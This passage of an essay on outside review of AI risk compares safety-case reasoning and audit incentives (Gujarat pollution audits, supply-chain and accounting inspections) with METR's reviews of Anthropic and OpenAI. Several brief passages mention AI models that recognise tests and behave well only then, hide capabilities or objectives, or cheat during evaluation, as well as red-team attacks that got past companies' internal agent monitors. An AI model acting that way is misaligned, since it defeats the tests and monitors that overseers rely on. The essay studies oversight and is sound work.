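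The reviewers also asked whether the tests measured the right thing. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to realise that finishing a task required changing a configuration file. Failing nine versions of one puzzle is much weaker evidence than failing nine different puzzles. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability that would matter in real use.

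Checking that users will get the tested version is partly a formality. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams has a separate box for the claim that "the tested software is the actual software", which a developer could support by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, whereas in practice it might work with memory, tools and other software. Matching fingerprints would not answer that objection, so the developer would have to test the whole system.

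A clause in the terms of service is poor evidence that users will not add tools to a model. The developer could give its testers the tools that users are likely to have, and block others. If it lets people download the model, it cannot reliably do either, because it no longer controls what they connect to the model. It also cannot effectively take the model back, as Goemans and colleagues point out. A developer that allows downloads should probably drop the claim that users will not add tools.

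A developer that took these objections seriously might say that skilled testers got no useful help from the model in 5,000 attempts, using it through the company's own service with a listed set of tools. It might add that it will test again if any of these conditions change. This is less impressive than saying the model "cannot" help, but much easier to check.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a way to judge how much a test result is worth. As with a reviewer's pass, the worth depends on how much likelier the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they describe is

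[P(result | claim true) − P(result | claim false)] / [P(result | claim true) + P(result | claim false)]

Suppose a harmless model would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would fail 60% of the time because the testers did not try hard. The measure is 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23, where 0 means the evidence is useless and 1 is the maximum. If better testers cut the 60% to 10%, the measure rises to about 0.81. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers on these judgements. They think the benefit comes from having to consider that the claim might be false. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that the exercise made them examine DeepMind's evidence from different angles, but they considered the required probabilities too subjective to publish.

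### What a weak argument costs

Defenders also expect review to improve arguments that the reviewer never sees, because developers will not want to submit something likely to fail.

A simple model shows when this should happen. Say that acceptance is worth 10 to the developer and rejection costs it 5. A reviewer catches a weak argument with probability *d* and always passes a strong one. On average, submitting a weak argument yields

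10(1 − *d*) − 5*d* = 10 − 15*d*

If the developer first spends *c* on making the argument strong, it gets 10 − *c*, so strengthening is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than 15*d*. The developer will spend up to 1.5 if a careless reviewer catches one weak argument in ten, and up to 7.5 if the reviewer catches half. If rejection carries no penalty, the 7.5 falls to 5.

The developer can also withdraw, for a payoff of zero. This is the sensible choice if the reviewer catches more than two-thirds of weak arguments and strengthening the argument would lower the developer's payoff by more than 10, perhaps because the system is dangerous. If rejection carries no penalty, the developer has no reason to withdraw, because a weak argument might still be approved. If it can submit the same weak argument to three reviewers in turn, each of whom catches half of such arguments, it has an 87.5% chance of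 approval.

The 15 in the formula is the difference between the developer's payoffs from acceptance and rejection. This difference may be small for a company that can release its model whatever the reviewer says. If the company loses only 1 from the bad publicity of a critical review, a reviewer who catches half of all weak arguments gives it a reason to spend only 0.5 on improvement. The defenders' argument therefore depends on the reviewer's authority as much as on the reviewer's skill.

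The assumption that strong arguments always pass is also generous. A reviewer who rejects 50% of weak arguments and 40% of strong ones gives the developer a reason to spend only 15 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 1.5, which is no more than the careless reviewer did. A hostile reviewer therefore gives developers little reason to improve unless the reviewer can also tell strong arguments from weak ones, which takes time. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months.

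*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a repaired argument. Its safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, builds on DeepMind's but relies much more on safeguards and oversight. Many of the listed defeaters would be fatal to an argument that rested on inability alone. One is that an AI system might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with skilled humans would understate the risk. According to the paper, there is a strong case for removing the inability part. Because this was an exercise on paper rather than a company's release decision, it shows that criticism can improve an argument but doesn't show that developers will accept the expense.

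Experiments on accountability also partly support this argument. In a 1999 review of these experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know, but tend to shift towards the audience's views when they know what those views are.

### Holding developers to what they wrote

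A safety case is also useful after the review, because circumstances change. A developer might argue that its model is safe on the assumption that only vetted laboratories will have access, then open the model to everyone six months later. Because the assumption is written down, critics can point out that the developer's argument no longer applies, without having to show that the wider release is dangerous. The developer then has to produce a new argument.

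Several proposals build on this idea. In their template, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer will watch for new kinds of attack and revise its case when they appear. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when a key one fails. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep refuted defeaters on file for later reviewers, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each dismissal. If a developer dismissed a doubt in March because its model could not browse the web, a reviewer in September can ask whether that is still true.

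This matters more for AI than for most products, because DeepMind has commercial reasons to develop the abilities whose absence its argument depends on. Situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make a model more useful. Car makers do not usually try to build in the faults that their safety cases rule out. Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would show that it had expired.

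A developer can escape this scrutiny by being vague, because nobody can hold a company to an assumption that has no clear meaning. The DeepMind case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. If the record stays confidential, only the few people who can read it can use it.

### Sound arguments and safe systems

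Reviewers judge the case for a system rather than the system itself, so they may reject a safe system with a badly written case or approve a dangerous one with a good case.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A sound argument that a system is safe would show that it is, but reviewers cannot observe soundness directly. In the method of Bloomfield and colleagues, software can check validity, while soundness depends on people judging that the premises are credible. A valid argument with a false premise can therefore pass review if all the reviewers believe the premise.

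DeepMind's argument came close to illustrating this. In simplified form, it held that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such stealth, and that the model therefore could not cause severe harm. The conclusion follows well enough from the premises. The reviewers challenged the first premise by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. DeepMind could answer that it was writing about deliberate scheming, not accidents, but its headline claim was not limited to scheming. Reviewers who shared DeepMind's view of the danger might never have thought of the CrowdStrike example.

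An argument can be doubtful even when each of its premises is probably true. If it needs seven independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates that to be 95% confident in a seven-part fragment of a cyber safety case, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in every part. A complete case would have many more parts. Separate lines of argument for the same conclusion would reduce the confidence needed in each part, but few people can honestly claim 99.3% confidence in a forecast of how attackers or their own executives will behave.

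The cost model also shows why developers might learn to pass review without making their systems safer, as the critics fear. Suppose that strengthening the argument costs 4, while improving its wording costs 1 and lowers the chance of detection from 50% to 10%. The developer gets 6 from strengthening the argument and 10 − 1.5 − 1, or 7.5, from rewording it, so it will choose the rewording. *Defeater Cards* warns of superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For example, an author who raises ten easy doubts and answers them all could look more thorough than one who admits to a single hard doubt.

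Defenders can reasonably reply that people can at least test explicit premises one by one. Many premises in a safety case are about ordinary events that a reviewer can count. If a developer says its monitor catches 95% of attempts to misuse the model, and it catches only 140 of the 200 that a reviewer stages, the argument can no longer rely on that premise. Polishing the document helps a developer much less when the reviewer runs the test than when the reviewer only reads the document.

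The reply works less well for the premises that matter most. Tests cannot show that the developer's list of dangers is complete, or that a model is not hiding what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence requires not only testing but also a thorough understanding of how the critical parts of the system work inside. Developers cannot yet offer that understanding for large AI models.

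Testing premises separately can also miss how they interact. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and a monitor independently catches 95% of the rest, one attack in 400 gets past both. But if the same trick defeats both, the figure could be as high as one in 20, and each safeguard would still pass its own test. A hostile reviewer would add "the safeguards fail independently" as a premise, then test it by attacking both safeguards together.

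## Whether changing who pays and picks the reviewer changes the findings

Critics and defenders of AI risk review can agree that many audits are empty and still disagree about why. Auditors may write empty reports because their clients choose and pay them, or because any audit eventually becomes a ritual. Having someone else choose and pay the auditors should improve the reports in the first case but make little difference in the second. Researchers can test this where someone has measured the same thing twice, and the best test comes from factories in western India.

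### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

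Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. Manufacturers went to court, without success, to have the audit requirement scrapped because the regulator was not following up on the audits.

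The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement on all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
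- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

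Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, and they placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

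Out of 100 such plants, 41 were within the limit and the auditors passed 93, so they must have passed at least 52 of the 59 that were over it. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%, which makes the old audit very close to a pure ritual review for this pollutant.

Across all the pollutants, the old system did somewhat better and the new one did much better:

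| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant really was, at most | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Pollution also varies from day to day, so two accurate readings ten days apart can fall on opposite sides of the limit. But this variation would not explain why readings cluster just below the limit, or why the results differ so much between two randomly chosen groups of plants. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

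Better auditors do not explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new one. When the researchers compared the firms' reports with the engineers' readings, the difference between the systems was in the same direction but might have been due to chance. The firms that filed flattering reports under the old system evidently knew how to take a proper reading, because they filed harsher reports under the new one.

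### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants together, but nearly all of it was in water. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

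The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, probably because an honest audit put them at the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 50% above the limit. New York's auditors of hiring software also reported bad results, but nobody had to act on them.

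Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced the first three together. They have some evidence on the bonus, since reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group also filed no audit in a typical year, a problem that more honest auditing does not fix.

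Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can choose. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also require random selection. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, points out that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when the two conflict, and that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits.

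### When the factory pays

The Gujarat reform changed both who picked the auditor and who paid. Audits of factories that supply multinational companies give some idea of what payment does by itself. The companies rely on private auditors to find out whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or lock the fire exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. Each factory was audited at least twice, so they could compare its results across audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, auditors recorded about 5.9, or 8% fewer. When the team included somebody who had audited the factory before, they recorded about 6.2, or 4% fewer.

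These effects are much smaller than those in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had usually not shopped around for a lenient auditor. If so, the power to choose the auditor distorts findings more than the fee does. The comparison is loose, though, because the Gujarat researchers knew the true pollution levels, while Short and colleagues had only the violations that auditors wrote down. Their study was also not an experiment. The auditing company's managers said they assigned staff by language and availability, which makes a hidden bias less likely but does not rule it out.

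A count of violations can also hide how serious they are, because a locked exit and an inadequate first-aid kit each add one to the total. Missing one violation out of six or seven changes the count only slightly, but people can die if the missed one is a locked exit. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory to a respected labour standard weeks earlier.

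Some of the variation came from sources other than incentives. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses would offset the difference associated with the factory paying for the audit. Auditors with more years in the job also recorded more violations, though the gain tapered off. A returning auditor may find fewer violations just by looking in the same places as last time, without being corrupt or friendly with the managers.

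### Inspecting the auditors

AI risk reviewers mostly give opinions, which can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as engineers can do with a pollution reading. Financial auditors also give opinions, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects their work. It examines a selection of each firm's audits and publishes reports on what it finds.

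Part of an auditor's job is to judge whether a company's internal controls would keep serious errors out of its accounts. Power called this control of control. The PCAOB's inspectors add another layer by checking how auditors reached that judgement, which seems likely to produce paperwork. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) examined what audit firms did after inspectors criticised them between 2010 and 2013.

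The criticised firms became tougher on their clients. The predicted chance that an auditor would declare a client's controls ineffective was 2.0% for firms near the bottom of the range of deficiency rates and 5.2% for firms near the top. DeFond and Lennox found that the extra adverse opinions went to clients whose accounts for the same period contained material misstatements, which suggests that auditors were not failing more clients just to look strict. The larger firms also raised their fees, which is consistent with doing more work. The evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the study has no comparison group of uninspected US firms and inspectors do not choose audits at random.

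The inspectors checked whether each firm had done enough testing to support its verdict, and never criticised a firm in the sample for reaching the wrong one. Somebody could inspect AI risk reviewers the same way, without knowing whether the AI system will ever cause a disaster. But the economists needed the misstated accounts to show that the inspections had helped, and AI risk review has no comparable evidence about catastrophes.

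Inspections work less well when people can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that the inspections audit firms run on their own teams are often predictable. Teams worked harder on the audits that would be inspected, then returned to their previous level of effort after a good rating.

Inspectors can also become lenient. In its inspections for 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it examined at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% for 2024 and 8% for 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The drop is too big to be chance. The post's author suspects that the inspectors eased off because the board's own regulator had replaced most of the board's members and cut its budget, but admits that this is speculation. Better audits would also have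 produced these figures. If the same doubt arose in Gujarat, a third team could check by measuring the chimney's emissions again.

### What a second team could recheck in an AI review

A regulator who wanted to copy the Gujarat scheme for AI would need something to measure again. Three parts of a review qualify:

- Test results. A second team can run the same tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and number of attempts.
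- Whether practice matches the documents. If a developer says that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights, a checker can turn up unannounced and ask for the last 50 approvals.
- Whether other reviewers find the same flaws. A second team can examine the developer's argument without seeing the first team's list.

Nobody can recheck the final judgement that the risk is acceptable.

Test results are the closest match to pollution readings, but a 20% sample would not be enough. If each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, a reviewer who misreports ten results has an 89% chance of being caught, but one who misreports a single result has only a 20% chance. Sampling worked in Gujarat because auditors routinely misreported their readings. A safety case may depend on a single result, so the second team should repeat every test that the conclusion depends on and sample only the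 rest.

Repeating a flawed test does not correct its flaws. A factory could run its filters only on the day of a scheduled audit, which is one reason the engineers came unannounced. But a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, even unannounced ones. Two teams would then get the same reassuring result, and an accuracy bonus would reward the first team for it.

Comparing two teams' lists of flaws gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 15/0.6, or 25, and the teams have missed two. If only three flaws appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 100, with 68 missed. The method assumes that the teams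 work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the teams share blind spots, the estimate will be too low. Planting known flaws would be a further check.

The final judgement is different because it combines a forecast with a decision about how much risk to accept. One panel might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, and no site visit would show which was right. Even if they agreed on the number, they might disagree about whether the benefits justified the risk. Gujarat's auditors did not have to make either judgement, because they were comparing dust measurements with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

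A regulator could ask a second panel for its opinion, but should be careful about paying the first panel to match it. A pollution auditor who gets a bonus for matching the engineers' measurements can earn it most easily by measuring properly, whereas a risk reviewer who gets a bonus for matching a second panel has to predict what other experts will think. That rewards conventional opinions, and a reviewer who has noticed something new would lose the bonus by reporting it.

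### What survives of the ritual argument

Two parts of the Gujarat reform do not require repeat measurements. A regulator could assign reviewers to AI developers and pay the reviewers from a common fund, perhaps raised by a levy on the industry. Developers now choose which outside assessors to let in, and this change would stop them from dropping a critical one. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few people can do the work and they need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need such time to prepare. The supply-chain results are a reason to end those assignments after a fixed term.

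This evidence contradicts the broadest form of the ritual argument. The Gujarat audits had useless reports, a passive regulator and strict rules that nobody enforced, yet the same auditors became far more honest within two years. Governments can change the arrangement behind the critics' premise that everybody gains from a pass. The same is true of much of the premise that organisations learn to pass, at least where somebody can measure the facts again and acts on the results.

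But better incentives only make reviewers report the flaws they can see. A pass from the lenient reviewer described earlier raised confidence only from 80% to 81%. Suppose a reform makes this reviewer reject every argument with a visible flaw and still pass 95% of sound ones. If a competent reviewer could see a flaw in 60% of unsound arguments, a pass would now raise confidence to about 90%. If the share is only 20%, a pass would raise it to about 83%, little more than before the reform.

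Which figure is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of argument. Anyone with enough access can see inflated test scores, missing safeguards and rules that staff ignore, so the Gujarat result is good grounds for optimism about these problems. But even the most honest reviewer may be unable to detect a hidden objective in a model or a danger that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a second team could have repeated the DNA laboratories' tests and got the same numbers, but the samples would still have been too easy.

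Somebody also has to want the reform. J-PAL says that Gujarat's regulator approached the researchers in 2009 because it already suspected its audits were unreliable, whereas Meyer and Rowan would have expected the regulator to avoid finding out whether they were.

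## What outside reviews of frontier AI developers have found and changed

Like Gujarat's regulator, several AI developers have given outside critics access. The critics have now published enough for readers to compare their objections with what the companies did next.

Outside reviews of frontier AI developers have given some support to both critics and defenders of AI risk review. Critics who consider it a ritual should expect reviewers to endorse the developer's verdict, developers to change some wording, and releases to go ahead as planned. Defenders should expect specific objections, arguments that improve under criticism, and developers who discover problems while preparing for a review.

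### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic largely set the scope of these reviews, because METR was responding to arguments the company had written.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models carried a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR's reviewers drafts with and without redactions so they could judge what it was withholding from the public. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they agreed with the risk verdict, although one disagreement slightly lowered their confidence.

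In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic was revising it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the 3 March version, METR wrote that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly but could add analysis in some places. METR also published its review of the 11 February version.

METR objected much more strongly in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to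 such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR still accepted the conclusion. It would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone, but METR's own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. A lack of public reports is often poor evidence of safety, but it is better evidence here than it would be about a hidden objective, because the model was already on the market and a company that had automated a whole field with it would have had reasons to publicize it.

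So METR thought Anthropic had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. A reviewer performing a ritual would have approved the reasoning as well as the answer. Anthropic then answered about two dozen questions, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took into account changes it expected the company to make. METR still advised readers to rely on the original review. This was good practice, because if a reviewer comments privately and the public sees only the corrected report, outsiders don't learn what the developer's work looked like before a critic read it.

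But the review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which customers were already using.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's fifth review centered on whether the pace of AI progress had doubled compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic treats such a doubling as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself dangerously fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company, in its 186-page risk report of August 2026, judged that it had not reached this threshold but expressed limited confidence in that assessment.

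*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research with the private version, which METR read. Publicly, Anthropic said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

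In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it thought it was "plausible that they had" crossed the company's threshold.

METR had also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with about 16 for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would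 not surprise them. Using Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, they estimated a rate 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

All of these ranges extend well above and below two. The figures are for October, not July, so they can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold when it wrote its report, but they do suggest that nobody could have been confident either way. "Less than two" was a defensible reading of Anthropic's central estimate, but it reassured readers more than the evidence justified. Only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

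Readers cannot check METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since a safety review should not speed up the race, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent and equally competent. METR did at least list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

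### What a published disagreement is worth

METR's objections are good evidence that its reviewers challenged the company. The reviewers understood the material and published specific criticisms that the company would rather not have read. These criticisms make the models safer only if somebody acts on them.

An objection is also weak evidence of whether the developer's conclusion is right, because a diligent reviewer finds fault with good and bad reports alike. If a reviewer raises a serious objection to 80% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones, an objection to an argument that was 80% likely to be sound lowers that probability only to about 78%. A review should therefore be judged by whether the reviewer withholds approval when an argument fails.

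METR endorsed Anthropic's overall verdict in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. The verdict may have been correct each time, but a lenient reviewer would have produced the same record. The May review is some evidence against leniency, because METR said what it would have concluded without the additional evidence. However, METR hasn't had to tell Anthropic in public that a risk was unacceptable.

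Published criticism can increase false assurance. A company that publishes a harsh review looks open, so readers may trust the next favourable one more than they should.

### OpenAI and the releases that moved

OpenAI has let METR do comparable work. OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as open-ended, with independent teams applying their own methods. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model and used AI to check its reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), deliberate underperformance seemed unlikely, but the check also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the test results could be misleading, and its answers raised METR's confidence.

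OpenAI's answers were self-reported, and readers did not see all of them. Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, said that the published version omitted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, but that these omissions had not affected the conclusions.

METR made the clearest request for changes when it recommended revisions to OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, models that anyone can download. It then published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

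METR has also found faults in the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that also found new weaknesses. These findings are harder for a company to dispute than the implications of a survey, because somebody actually got past its monitor. The company can also test a fix by asking the same person to try again.

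A broader exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR planned the exercise as a periodic assessment of whole companies, so that scrutiny would not depend on a public release. However, the companies approved which private information METR could disclose, and they could drop out silently. Favourable reports may therefore make the industry look better than it is, because a company that expected a bad report could easily avoid one.

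No public evidence links any of METR's reviews to a delayed or cancelled release, but government intervention has affected releases. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. METR published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol during the limited preview. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities.

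The effect of outside reviews on training is harder to judge. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. METR's findings may have contributed to the decision, but an outsider can't tell how much.

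Critics therefore have a strong point about the reviewers' limited authority. The reviewers have changed documents and found weaknesses in safeguards, but a model validator at a bank would also hope to have the power to stop a bad model.

### The access agreements of late 2026

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's older terms let the company redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But this was a light review based solely on Anthropic's own report, so there was less to hide than in the eleven-week assessment, from which Anthropic removed a lot. Reviewers with greater access can find more that a company might redact.

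On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so readers should see more under the new terms if the company keeps to the narrower categories.

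OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Delays matter more in AI than in most industries because a review published three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

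SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor for some such relationships.

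The complaint about independence is partly right. METR took no payment for its work on acceleration, so it does not have the Gujarat auditors' fee problem. But it did use free computing credits from Anthropic, and it can't study the company's unreleased models without the company's permission. Friendships could also soften its judgement. These ties have not stopped METR from publishing criticisms, but nobody outside knows what a reviewer without them would have written.

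Large US banks in one survey had an average of 115 people validating models, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Anthropic also has its own risk staff, whose work METR examines, so six people may be enough to check a few important claims in depth, but they cannot check everything. The most serious gap is in METR's authority, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement, even though it has given up its veto since Gyges wrote in September.

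Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Employee-like access makes tests harder to repeat in one respect, because few other people will be able to run them.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to help readers comparing these arrangements tell a deep review from a shallow one. That month the lead author, Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, also launched an institute, AVERI, to promote independent safety audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

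The levels measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit could still find serious safety problems.

- Level 1 is roughly the practice of January 2026, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information, so that they depend less on the company's word. The proposal makes it a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
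- Level 3 would leave still less to trust.
- Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", strong enough for countries to rely on in an agreement with one another.

METR's work at Anthropic probably belongs above Level 1, since METR's staff could question employees and examine internal data. It is far below Level 4, and neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

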